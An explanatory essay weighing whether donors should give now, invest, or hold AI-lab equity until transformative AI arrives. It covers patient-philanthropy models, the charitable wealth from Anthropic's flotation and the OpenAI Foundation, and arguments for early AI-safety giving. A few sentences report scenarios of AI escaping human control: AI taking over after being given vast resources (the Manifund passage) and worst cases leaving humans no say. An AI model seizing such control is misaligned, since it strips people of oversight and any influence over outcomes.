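# Giving money away before transformative AI: when to donate, and whether to spend savings on AI safety

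## The choice donors face and the money waiting to be given

Donation timing is the question of when to give away money already intended for charity. Foundations have long disagreed about this, with some spending everything within a founder's lifetime and others paying out a small part of an endowment each year indefinitely. The prospect of very powerful AI has given donors something like a deadline, though nobody knows when it will come.

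Suppose a donor has set aside $100,000. She could give it all this year, invest it for ten years and give away whatever it is then worth, or hold it until AI systems do most of the world's research, when money might buy a great deal of machine work in a short time. Each option has serious defenders, most of whom share her aim of doing as much good as possible. They disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, what her investments will earn before then, what other donors will do, and how much money the charities she favours can use well, none of which she can look up.

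Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Many people who expect it also expect an intelligence explosion, or takeoff, a period when AI does the research that improves AI, so progress speeds up sharply. A donor who holds her money for that period is betting that she will recognise it and still be able to spend. Her AI timelines are her probabilities for when transformative AI will arrive, and her spending rate is the share of her fund that she gives away each year. That rate is 100% if she gives everything now, 10% if she starts by giving $10,000 from a $100,000 fund, and 0% while she waits.

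Whether a donor should give now or wait depends heavily on the risk of waiting. If her investments earn 7% a year, $100,000 grows to about $197,000 in ten years. To compare that sum with giving now, she applies a discount rate, the yearly rate at which she counts later good for less than present good. This rate includes the chance that later giving becomes impossible or useless. If she sees a 3% chance each year that her opportunity disappears, it has a 74% chance of lasting ten years (0.97^10). The $197,000 is then worth about $145,000 today, more than the $100,000 she could give now, so she should wait. If the yearly risk is 10%, the chance of lasting falls to 35% and the same sum is worth about $69,000, so she should give now. The two options are equal at a yearly risk of about 6.5%.

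This calculation assumes that a dollar does the same amount of good whenever she spends it, but in most causes each extra dollar does less good as total spending rises, because the best projects tend to get money first. In a common simple model, the good done is proportional to the logarithm of total spending, so every doubling of a field's budget adds the same amount of good. A dollar given when the field spends $10 million does a tenth as much good as one given when it spends $1 million. Her decision therefore depends on other people's plans and on how well two or three AI companies do.

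### Why powerful AI bears on timing

Powerful AI could end donors' influence. In the worst case it kills everyone, or leaves people with no say over what happens next, and a fund held until 2036 does nothing. Milder outcomes could also permanently end a donor's influence. A government or company in control of the most capable systems might have no reason to care what charities want, or the law might stop protecting the donor's property. A donor who sees a 50% chance of something like this within ten years is accepting an average yearly risk of 6.7%, enough to cancel a 7% return. In practice the risk would be concentrated around the arrival of powerful AI instead of spread evenly over the decade, so waiting to give until takeoff has begun remains an option.

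AI could also multiply her wealth by speeding up economic growth. Investors may then earn far more than 7%, and holders of lab equity (shares in companies that build the most advanced AI) may earn the most. This favours waiting, provided she can still sell the shares and spend the proceeds in time to make a difference.

Finally, it could make money matter less. Cheap machine labour might cure diseases and end poverty without her help, or a small number of people might settle the important questions early, in ways no grant could change. Either would make later donations less valuable, which favours giving sooner. The three effects can easily occur together. If lab shares rise twentyfold, she will have twenty times as much to give, but so will thousands of employees and founders with charitable plans.

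### Anthropic's shares

Such employees and founders now exist. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public in November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, as Canelakes reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). Charitable money is supposed to flow from the company through three channels, each on a different timetable.

The first is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares into it, 5% of the company as counted in June, worth about $70 billion at the flotation price. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic said its board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If that baseline is $83 a share, as the news site TechCrunch reported, the first addition could come at $124.50, and the fund would then hold roughly $150 billion.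 With these additions, the fund would grow faster than the share price, and it would be largest in futures where AI has done best commercially. Anthropic has not announced a timetable for spending any of it.

Employees are the second channel. About half of the staff pledge shares to charity through a programme in which the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. Canelakes cited TechCrunch's estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion, which would draw some $53 billion in matching shares, both at a share price of $95. Lockups, which bar insiders from selling for a time after a flotation, cover most of this stock for up to 180 days. James Pollard (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their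 shares until spring 2027.

The seven co-founders are the third. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and together the pledges are worth $112 billion at the flotation price. But Anthropic described them in its stock-market filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force, and the founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients. Their lockup lasts up to 365 days, though they may sell some shares at around 180 days. They have little need to hold on to the stock to keep control of the company. Sataua explained in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026) that a founder could give away 98% of the shares held at the flotation and still help direct the founders' joint block of votes.

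At $83 a share, the three channels total about $248 billion, or two-fifths of the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025. That total is somewhat unreliable because it consists entirely of shares in one company. Sataua valued the founders' pledge at $79 billion in late October, using the latest private price. Four weeks later the pledge was worth $112 billion, although nobody had promised more shares. The stock opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two sessions later.

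### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reorganised in October 2025 as a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The assets reported in the foundation's tax filing for that year, which The New York Times obtained, made it the largest charity in the United States. It held about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to the extract in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of that was equity in OpenAI, and the other $26.8 billion was rights to more shares. The foundation had begun the year with about $14 million on hand.

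The OpenAI Foundation made about $41 million in grants for 2025, a spending rate of 0.025%. That is slightly more per day than the $100,000 donor has in total. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the foundation acquired its present stake only in the autumn and had hardly any staff to make grants. Nearly all the money went to a single programme, for which the foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* records $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 community groups across the United States.

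The foundation's giving has since sped up considerably. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, by its chair, Bret Taylor, announced in March 2026 that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. This was the start of a longer-term commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants within eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news summary, IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Even $1 billion a year would be only 0.6% of its assets, so if the shares grow at any ordinary rate, the foundation will get richer while it spends.

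### The funders already at work

AI safety, the technical research, policy work and advocacy meant to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, has so far depended on a few much smaller fortunes. The largest belongs to Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who give through Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025). Pollard put its grants since 2014 at more than $8 billion, including grants for global health, animal welfare and effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to wherever they do the most good. The couple invested early in Anthropic and moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025, so some of Coefficient Giving's future budget may depend on Anthropic shares, as the other donors' giving does.

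Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told a public discussion in July 2026 that the organisation could expand considerably, as Pollard reported. One reason he gave was that it wanted to spend faster now that more money was on its way. Berger has billions to allocate, but he does not expect to dominate the field as the new money comes in. The increase he had just made, however, was for global health, where Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to the grantmaker GiveWell to $1 billion.

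Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded work on the dangers of AI for more than a decade. He too has equity in an AI lab, as one of the investors who put $124 million into Anthropic in 2021.

### What has been promised and what has arrived

The sums above differ greatly in how close they are to reaching charities. The founders' $112 billion is a pledge, and they can legally change their minds. The OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion is legally committed in the sense that a nonprofit owns it and must use it for its mission, but that doesn't determine when the money will be given out. Anthropic's fund is harder to classify because the company has transferred the shares, but to a limited liability company that it owns outright. Anthropic chose that form over a 501(c)(3), the US tax class for ordinary charities, to keep its freedom to switch between kinds of giving.

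Many employees will use a donor-advised fund (DAF), a US account for money that a donor has given to charity and deducted from taxable income but has not yet passed to a working charity. The donor cannot take the money back, but no rule requires a yearly payout, so it can reach working charities well after it enters the fund. For example, in November 2026 Anthropic pledged $50 million to support charities in the Bay Area until the end of 2027, using a DAF hosted by the San Francisco Foundation. An initial 1% of the money, $500,000, went to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local recipients.

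Opinions differ on how fast the rest will move. Adam Nash, who runs the DAF provider Daffy, told Pollard that people working in AI "are giving now", but his firm is one of Anthropic's partners in the scheme and gains from the business. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, also expects AI donors to act with more urgency than earlier wealthy donors, because they believe AI's danger and promise are both extreme. But he added that few technology executives have ever "managed to empty the safe". The record so far supports his caution, though it will be spring at the earliest before most of Anthropic's staff can be judged on this.

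Most of this wealth is not promised to AI safety either. Anthropic gave AI's effects on jobs as an example of what the Public Benefit Fund might address, and Olson noted in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) that the company will keep much of its safety research in-house. The founders have named no recipients. At the OpenAI Foundation, safety in the relevant sense is one part of one programme. Wojciech Zaremba, who heads that resilience programme, reported in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for cybersecurity, defences against engineered pandemics, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models themselves. He gave no figure for model safety. By comparison, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets alone.

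Some of the new money will surely still reach AI safety. Olson described Anthropic's founders and some of its staff as having close ties to effective altruism, which counts AI safety among its main causes. The OpenAI Foundation announced in September 2026 that Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on keeping AI systems under human control, had joined its board. A donor who cares about AI safety has to guess how much of the new money will come and when, because new donors may fund the best projects before she does.

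## The case for patience: invest the money and give later

Patient philanthropy means investing charitable money for a long time, perhaps centuries, to give more later. Its main theorist is Philip Trammell, an economist who developed the idea at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute. In *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...*, an interview by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), he argues that in ordinary times, a donor who cares about people equally regardless of when they live should usually invest most of her money.

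### Why waiting pays when others are impatient

Most people would rather have a good thing now than the same thing in ten years, and they care less about their great-grandchildren than about themselves. Economists call this pure time preference, and Trammell argues that it raises interest rates, which benefits patient donors. Suppose investments return 6% a year, while rising incomes make it 4% more expensive each year to improve someone's life by a given amount. A donor who waits a year can then do about 2% more good. If everyone cared about next year as much as this year, people would save more, which would push the return down towards 4%. The return stays at 6% because people want extra compensation for waiting. A donor who doesn't mind waiting still gets the extra 2%, and over a century it lets her do about seven times as much good.

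Land prices show roughly how little most buyers will pay for the distant future. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that a hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land outright. Someone who buys the land and sells the lease therefore gets the use of the land from year 100 onwards for about a tenth of the purchase price.

He also considered a case deliberately unfavorable to his own side, in which poverty has disappeared and the fund can only go to people in rich countries who are already 250 times richer than their counterparts today. At 4.4% a year, the fund would grow 165,000-fold in 279 years. He calculated that giving it to those people would add more welfare than giving the original sum to the world's poorest now. This holds only if extra money still makes very rich people slightly better off, and if helping the badly off has no special moral weight. Trammell uses the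 plan, which he doesn't recommend, to argue that even a poor use of the money eventually beats giving today if returns stay ahead for long enough.

Actual returns and incomes also favor waiting, but by a modest margin. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a forum post about giving cash to the world's poor, compares a 5.2% real return on global shares with income growth of 2.62% a year at the threshold of the poorest tenth. If a dollar's value to someone halves when their income doubles, waiting gains about 2.6% a year. But GiveWell sometimes assumes a steeper fall, according to the author's comment on the post, with a 1% rise in income cutting a dollar's value by about 1.59%. For a small gift, that reduces the gain from waiting to about 1% a year, which a 1% yearly chance of losing the money would cancel.

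*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (Bouchard, 2025) argues that if shares are a good investment, a donor can give poor people the money now and let them buy shares. If they would rather buy food or a roof, they presumably gain more from those. Trammell replied in a comment on the post that donors should serve both the recipients and their descendants, even if that means being "more patient than they prefer". This is partly a moral claim, and a donor who won't overrule living people for the sake of their descendants has much less reason to wait.

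Bouchard also compared the number of lives saved by giving now and by giving in a century. At $5,500 a life, $10 billion saves about 1.8 million people today. Invested at 7% for a century, it becomes $8.68 trillion, but if the poorest countries have by then reached present American incomes, saving a life might cost $7.5 million. The fund would then save about 1.2 million people, because its money would have grown 870-fold while the cost of saving a life had grown nearly 1,400-fold. Trammell answered that his argument implies only that some later date is probably better than now, not that waiting exactly 100 years is best.

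### How much to spend each year

A patient donor can still give some of her money now. To find the best spending rate, suppose one funder pays for a whole cause, so that her spending determines how much an extra dollar achieves. Let r be the yearly return on her investments and d her discount rate. Let n measure how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as she spends more, so that in a year when she spends x, the good an extra dollar does is proportional to x^(−n). The logarithmic model described earlier is the case n = 1.

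She can spend a dollar today or invest it and spend it in t years. By then it will have grown to e^(rt) dollars, but she values good done then only e^(−dt) times as much as good done now. In the best plan both options are worth the same to her, since otherwise she could do better by moving a dollar from one year to the other. So the good done by an extra dollar has to fall at a rate of r − d a year, which happens when her spending grows at (r − d)/n a year.

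If she spends a constant share s of the fund, then the fund, and her spending with it, grows at r − s. Setting the two growth rates equal gives

s = r − (r − d)/n = (d + (n − 1)r)/n.

With a 7% return and a 1% discount rate, the answer depends heavily on n.

| n | Value of the next dollar after spending doubles | Best yearly growth in spending | Best spending rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% of what it was | 12% | −5%: spend nothing yet |
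| 1 | 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 3% | 4% |

When n is 1, the return drops out of the formula and the best spending rate equals the discount rate. A higher return makes each saved dollar grow more, but it also makes the fund richer later, so an extra dollar matters less then. These two effects cancel exactly. In a recording by Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell recommended this as a rule of thumb for patient funders as a group. He estimated that the effective altruism movement was giving away about 5% of its assets a year, which would be right only if the yearly risks of waiting also came to about 5%, and he thought that was a little high.

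At n = 2 she should spend faster, because a large later budget would run into steeply diminishing returns. At n = 0.5 the formula gives no feasible spending rate. She would like her spending to grow by 12% a year, but the fund can grow by only 7% even if she spends nothing, so waiting another year always looks better. She needs a reason from outside the formula to stop waiting. Returns might fall, the risks might rise, or the fund might become so large that n is no longer 0.5. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, studied a more general version in which the interest rate, the discount rate and the cost of doing good can all change over time.

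### Waiting while others spend

A donor with $100,000 gives too little to a cause to change the value of the next dollar much, so she has no reason to spread her gifts out over time. Her best timing depends on whether the field as a whole is spending faster or slower than a patient donor would want. Trammell expects the field to spend too fast, because governments and most other funders are impatient.

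Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, modeled the timing of spending as a game between several funders who care about the same public good but have different discount rates. Each funder chooses when to spend based on what the others will do. In the simplest versions, patient funders spend nothing early on and impatient funders spend nothing later.

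Suppose two foundations each start with $100 million and support the same cause. Investments earn 7%, n is 1, and both foundations fix their plans at the start. One discounts the future at 5% a year and the other at 1%. If each were the only funder, they would begin by spending 5% and 1% of their funds a year. When both fund the cause, their plans are compatible only if the patient foundation spends nothing for about 36 years, while the impatient one spends its entire fund. By then the patient foundation has about $1.2 billion and begins to spend 1% of it a year. It would gain nothing by starting sooner, because the impatient foundation spends more in the early years than a patient funder would choose.

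The impatient foundation also starts by spending 6% a year instead of 5%, because it knows someone else will pay for the later years. If it can commit its money first, it can spend even faster and leave the patient foundation to take over sooner. Trammell calls this a "first-mover advantage". A patient funder who waits openly therefore encourages some of the fast spending she objects to.

Even so, he found that patience usually matters most to small funders. The smaller a patient funder's share of the initial money, the more she gains, proportionally, from following her own schedule instead of a less patient one, and this proportional gain grows without limit as her share approaches zero. By waiting, she can fund years that nobody else has provided for, instead of adding a little early on to a field that already has more money than she thinks it should.

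How long a patient donor must wait depends on the size of the cause. Phil Trammell guessed, in comments under *Phil Trammell: the case for ignoring the world's current problems*, that the wait would be about 50 years for a narrow cause with one other funder who is equally rich and about as impatient as most people. A fund meant to raise human consumption in general would have to wait until it owned a large part of the world's wealth, which might take a thousand years. He admitted that such a fund would probably never reach that point. If it had even a 0.5% chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be less than one in a hundred, so the case for it rests almost entirely on a very small chance of a huge result.

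The game has other weaknesses. Its patient funder gains because other funders leave room for her, but they may no longer do so by the time she spends. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that if there is a two-thirds chance that later funding will be so plentiful that hers is worthless, her expected impact falls only to a third, which large investment gains can outweigh. That is reasonable over centuries but much less so over ten years, when a 7% annual return only about doubles her money. Wiblin also pointed out that some work has to be done in order, just as builders can't put up the top floor first. Trammell thought that diminishing returns capture most of this, though he granted that his model didn't include such sequences. If early research makes later research possible, the early years are worth more than his model implies.

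### Losing the money or its purpose

A patient donor doesn't discount welfare just because it comes later, so her discount rate consists mainly of risks. Michael Dickens, an independent researcher, lists them in the forum post *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*: human extinction, changes in what money can achieve, expropriation (someone takes the fund) and value drift (the people in charge of the fund stop wanting what the donor wanted).

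Benjamin Franklin's bequests are the best-known test of investing money to give later. He left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to invest for 200 years. In 1990 Boston received $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million, according to the *Investing to give* report by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. At a steady 5% a year, £1,000 would have become £17 million. Trammell recalled that Boston had held low-return municipal bonds and that Philadelphia had spent its money after about a century. The gifts survived in some form for two centuries, but the growth that was supposed to justify the wait was disappointing.

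Other long-lived funds failed in different ways. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues about a man called Holdeen, who set up a trust to pay his descendants in a thousand years. His children sued after his death, and a judge gave them the money. Some medieval religious orders went from vows of poverty to palaces within about 200 years. Waqfs, charitable endowments under Islamic law, came to own perhaps a tenth or a fifth of some economies, including Egypt's, before states seized many of them or war destroyed them. A fund can also stick too closely to its original purpose. ScotsCare, an old London charity for poor Scots, may now have more money than it can use on the poor Scots left in London.

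Trammell put the combined risk of value drift and expropriation at about 0.5% a year, based on a quick look at institutions that had aimed to last and had fairly clear values. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, a post by Dickens, reached a similar figure from an estimate that nations have a 0.5% yearly chance of ceasing to exist. One commenter replied that many institutions have lasted for centuries only by changing their values wholesale, as the Catholic church has since the eleventh century. So 0.5% is probably too low for a donor who cares what her money does. Uncertainty about the rate, however, strengthens the case for waiting. A fund has a 37% chance of lasting a century if the yearly risk is certainly 1%, but a 57% chance if the risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%.

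All these figures are for institutions. Individuals seem to drift much faster, at around 10% a year according to the discussion under Dickens's post, though the rate may be lower among wealthier people. At 10%, a donor who keeps the money in her own account should give now even with a 7% return. Putting the money in a DAF prevents her from taking it back, but she could still come to favour worse charities.

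An institution can try to protect its purpose by writing it into a legal charter. Founders Pledge considered doing this for a long-term fund, whose stated purpose would be to bring "maximum benefit to all sentient beings", whenever and wherever they live. The wording leaves room for new moral ideas, but it is so broad that a later trustee could justify almost any grant under it. The charity later launched such a fund with $1 million in initial money, according to its *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*.

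The law is a more immediate limit. American private foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets a year. For a fund that earns 7% and should spend only 1%, this cuts growth from about 6% a year to 2%. Over a century, the fund would grow sevenfold instead of about 340-fold. Trammell said that charitable trusts in the United States and Britain are exempt from any such rule, whereas Bouchard cited the philosopher David Thorstad for the claim that most Western democracies forbid patient philanthropy. A donor would need a lawyer to find out what her own country allows. The rules could also change because patient funds succeed. Bouchard put the chance of a ban at about 100% if the funds tried to accumulate as much wealth and power as the theory predicts, and thought a ban would be right. Trammell conceded that the risk of seizure might grow with a fund's size, and suggested many separate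 funds instead of one giant one. But splitting up the money won't satisfy voters who object to how much patient donors own in total.

### Whether better opportunities lie ahead

Waiting also gives donors time to learn. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have paid for malaria nets, because they didn't exist and doctors didn't know about germs. In 2020, Founders Pledge tried to estimate the value of waiting for a donor who wants to improve the long-term future. Its model assumed a ten-year wait and multiplied three factors: investment growth, the chance that the money still goes to its intended purpose, and the change in how much good a dollar can do. In the model, investing had a 70% chance of doing more good than giving immediately, and did nine times as much good on average.

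Expected learning raises the average much more than investment returns do. Many of the experts Founders Pledge surveyed saw a real chance that new knowledge would make giving more than ten times as cost-effective within a decade, and those cases pull the average up. The model's 90% range ran from a tenth to nearly forty times the impact of giving now. For helping people alive today, where researchers had already learned a good deal, the average fell to 2.1 and the probability to 50%. Founders Pledge was considering whether to launch its fund when it did this work, and warned readers to treat the exact results with caution. It also left out gifts that raise more money for later, such as persuading other people to become donors. Trammell counts some of these as investment, and they could beat the stock market.

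Waiting also lets a donor keep money ready for a rare opportunity. *When Time Isn't Money* (Klausner, 2003) reported that Bill Gates had promised his foundation would pay to distribute an AIDS vaccine once one existed, even if this used up its $24 billion endowment. Meanwhile, the foundation was giving away roughly the 5% a year that the law required.

The rare opportunity may instead be now. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that we live at the hinge of history, because what people do over the next few centuries will decide whether humanity survives. The philosopher William MacAskill doubted this in a 2019 forum post that Wiblin and colleagues discussed with Trammell. Humanity could last another million centuries, so before looking at any evidence, one might give this century a one-in-a-million chance of being the most influential. Only overwhelming evidence would make that likely,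 and people tend to exaggerate the importance of their own time because they can see its dangers much more clearly than those of the year 50,000.

Toby Ord and Carl Shulman, who both study risks to humanity's future, replied to MacAskill in the comments. They thought centuries shouldn't start with equal odds of being the most influential, since earlier ones have more of the future left to shape. Extinction would also prevent any later century from having influence. Wiblin thought the replies might justify starting with about a 1% chance that this century is the most influential, and raising it to perhaps 10% after looking at evidence about the world.

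Trammell agreed that the odds aren't equal, but he didn't think this settled when to give. A fund that might be seized or drift from its purpose can't count on lasting a million centuries, so the case for giving now needs this century to be the most important of only the next ten or so. That is far easier to believe than MacAskill's one in a million, though Trammell wasn't convinced of it. The case also needs the present decade to be special, because someone who expects the next 400 years to be critical could still invest for 350 of them and spend far more at the end.

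Trammell gave another reason for doubt in the interview. If everyone knows of an extra 1% yearly risk of extinction, investors should demand about 1% more in return, which roughly compensates a donor for the risk of waiting. This only works if investors notice the danger and act on it, which Trammell thought they had failed to do during the Cuban missile crisis. He later granted in the comments on the interview that a higher risk can be a reason to spend more if his assumptions fail. For a donor, an unavoidable 1% yearly risk of extinction only adds one percentage point to her discount rate, but a danger that her money could remove for good may justify giving at once.

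The patience argument also applies less directly to preventing disasters than to helping people consume more. People's impatience affects the price of improving their own lives, because they buy much the same things themselves, but it has no such direct effect on the price of reducing extinction risk. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later*, a forum post about donors whose main concern is the far future, argues that the patience argument doesn't apply straightforwardly to them. The post leans towards spending now, without much confidence.

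Trammell made an exception for AI. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if someone thinks transformative AI is likely within about a decade, there is an important and fleeting opportunity to spend that donors shouldn't miss. If it is further off, he thought the choice became unclear again.

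## The case for giving most of it before powerful AI arrives

Some people who think transformative AI is only a few years away have taken Trammell's exception much further than he did. The fullest statement of their view is Daniel Eth and Ethan Perez's *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now rather than later*, posted in September 2025 on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on AI risk. Eth and Perez address people who own lab equity and plan to donate some of it to reduce that risk. They advise these owners to sell and give away most of it now, even if they expect the shares to grow far faster than the stock market.

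Perez leads a safety research team at Anthropic, according to *Ethan Perez*, his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He is therefore advising his own colleagues, and he and Eth both want AI regulation that the money might help to pass. They call the post "admittedly pretty one-sided" because they expect readers to already know the arguments for holding on to the money.

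Eth and Perez base much of their case on the expectation that far more money for AI safety will soon be available. Because giving has diminishing returns, donors as a group should spread it over time, and Eth and Perez think the group is giving too little in the early years. Trammell's small patient donor follows the same logic by saving for years that nobody else has provided for, but the two sides disagree about which years are underfunded.

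### Influence while few voters are watching

When Eth and Perez wrote, almost no American voters chose a candidate because of AI policy. They expect this to change after a serious AI accident or mass unemployment, when AI could matter to voters as much as inflation or immigration. Politicians would then pay more attention to what voters want, and advocates' money would have less influence on them.

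They also expect the price of influence to rise with AI shares, because opponents of regulation own them too. Suppose safety advocates have $10 million in AI shares to spend on a bill and the industry has $100 million. If the shares rise tenfold before either side spends, the advocates will have $100 million against $1 billion, which is still one-eleventh of the total. This assumes that influence depends on relative spending, which is plausible for a fight over a bill but not for laboratory research, where nobody is spending money to oppose the donor.

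The American midterm elections of November 2026 partly tested whether political spending was still effective. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, had formed to influence AI policy. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, wants light regulation, while Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that by June "pro-safety" groups had spent nearly $28 million and "pro-innovation" groups $22 million, so the safety side was no longer being outspent, at least in elections.

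It got little for the money. The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Bores lost to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. In the closest general election races, most Republicans supported by either network lost too. But a few days before the vote, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge thought the networks had pulled back because of public anger about data centres and jobs.

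The spending may itself have helped to close the window. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the industry's fundraising had made AI a more visible issue for voters. Still, only 35% of adults in an October survey named AI among the issues that mattered most to their vote, against 85% for the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Senior congressional staff may have rated it lower. In a spring survey reported in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% of them expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues. On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

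So election spending bought little even though AI was still a secondary issue. This counts against the idea that low salience makes all political influence cheap, but less so against Eth and Perez's main proposal to fund lobbying and long-term relationships with policymakers.

In a September poll that EconoTimes cited, 86% of adults supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. If voters start to insist on such standards, safety advocates may get much of what they want without paying for it. Later donations would then do less good, as Eth and Perez expect, but early ones would also be less necessary. Early donations would mainly help shape the details of the standards, because politicians in a hurry are likely to turn to experts they already know.

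### Work that takes calendar time

A donor can't buy a ten-year working relationship with a Senate committee in a month, however much money she has. Eth and Perez argue that people build reputations and contacts in policy through repeated dealings, and that an accident could create a brief opportunity to pass a law at any time. Groups that already have a draft bill and legislators' trust could use that opportunity, while a group founded that week probably couldn't.

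They add that small early laws can grow. Social Security began modestly, and the limited Civil Rights Act of 1957 set precedents for the much stronger acts of 1964 and 1965. They hope that CAISI, a small US government centre for AI standards, will grow too. Both historical examples are successes, and a fair test would also count the small programmes that stayed small or disappeared. It also took seven years to get from the first civil rights act to the first of the stronger ones. If transformative AI is two years away, a small programme started today may not have time to grow, so this argument is strongest for donors who expect somewhat longer.

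Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* applies the same reasoning to organisations and donors. A new organisation needs time to find out what works and to earn trust, and donors need practice before they can give away very large sums well. Manifund also objects to waiting until AI systems can run a foundation and do its research. It suggests that a donor who hands AI systems hundreds of billions of dollars to solve the problem of controlling AI may already have let them take over. It would rather spend while people still have some power. One of its suggestions is to give $100 million to Manifund's own grantmaking programme.

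### Grants that grow

Early grants can be a kind of investment. Eth and Perez point out that successful organisations often grow exponentially, so money that speeds up their growth may compound like money invested in shares. A larger organisation can train more people, raise more from other donors, and use large gifts when they come.

As an invented example, suppose an organisation spends $1 million this year and would grow by 20% a year without a grant. A $300,000 grant for recruiting and training raises its growth to 30% a year for four years. In the fourth year it spends $2.86 million instead of $2.07 million, a difference of about $780,000. If the donor had invested the $300,000 instead, she would have needed a return of 27% a year to cover that year's difference.

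The table gives the yearly return at which investing does as well as making the grant. A donor who can earn more than that should invest; otherwise, she should make the grant.

| Growth with the grant | Half the extra work survives, for one year | All of it survives, for one year | All of it survives, for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% a year | −12% | 5% | 25% |
| 30% a year | 7% | 27% | 51% |
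| 40% a year | 31% | 56% | 85% |

The grant does at least as well as investing at an ordinary 7% return, unless it adds only five points of growth and the gain doesn't last. Equity in an AI lab is much harder to beat. Eth and Perez consider a possible fivefold rise in Anthropic's value, which over four years would be about 50% a year. Only three of the nine grants in the table do better than that, one of them barely.

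The table understates the grant's value by leaving out the extra work in the first three years, about $820,000 in the 30% case. But it also treats the extra work as free, when other donors have to pay for nearly all of it. If they would have spent the money equally well elsewhere, the grant has only redirected it. If half the value of the extra work is a real gain, the figures in the second column become those in the first. The argument that grants compound is therefore strongest if later donors will have more money than good places to give it, because a larger organisation would then give them something useful to fund.

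### High returns and short timelines

Shares in AI labs will probably rise most if AI advances very quickly. Eth and Perez argue that donors would then have little time to use the money and would wish they had given sooner. If progress is slow, donors will have more time, but their shares will have gained less. A donor who looks only at her average return will miss this connection.

Suppose she holds $100,000 of lab shares for three years and considers two futures equally likely. In the fast one, takeoff begins at the end of the three years and her shares are worth $1 million. In the slow one, they are worth $150,000. Her shares would be worth $575,000 on average. But if a dollar in the fast future does only a tenth as much good as one given today, her $1 million does no more good than $100,000 would now. Waiting then does as much good on average as giving $125,000 today, only slightly more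 than giving the $100,000 she has.

In this example, giving now beats waiting only if a dollar in the fast future does less than a twentieth as much good as one today. Some donors expect that. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), Dickens plans his own giving on the assumption that money stops mattering after the singularity, another name for the takeoff. If a later dollar does even half as much good as one today, waiting is worth $325,000, far more than giving now.

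The same connection can also favour holding the shares. Eth and Perez accept some investment in AI as mission hedging, which means owning assets that pay off in the futures where a cause most needs money. A fast takeoff could be such a future, but the money would help only if donors still had time to spend it and something useful to buy.

Anthropic's rise in value since the post appeared shows how expensive selling early can be. The company was valued privately at $183 billion in September 2025 and went public at about $1.5 trillion fourteen months later. That is roughly an eightfold rise, though somewhat less per share because the company issued new shares. Selling and donating at the earlier price was better than waiting only if each dollar did several times as much good as a dollar given now. The best grants may have done that much good, but the average grant is less likely to have.

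Past gains don't prove that the shares will keep rising, and the labs could do badly as businesses. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026, fears that competition from cheap models will force labs to spend faster and faster while revenue never quite catches up. If that happens, powerful AI could arrive without making the labs' shareholders rich.

### Too much money in the same few companies

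This risk matters more because AI safety donors own so many of the same shares. Eth and Perez think these donors have invested too heavily in a few labs. If those companies fail, much of the expected funding disappears at once, and if they succeed, each donated dollar does less good.

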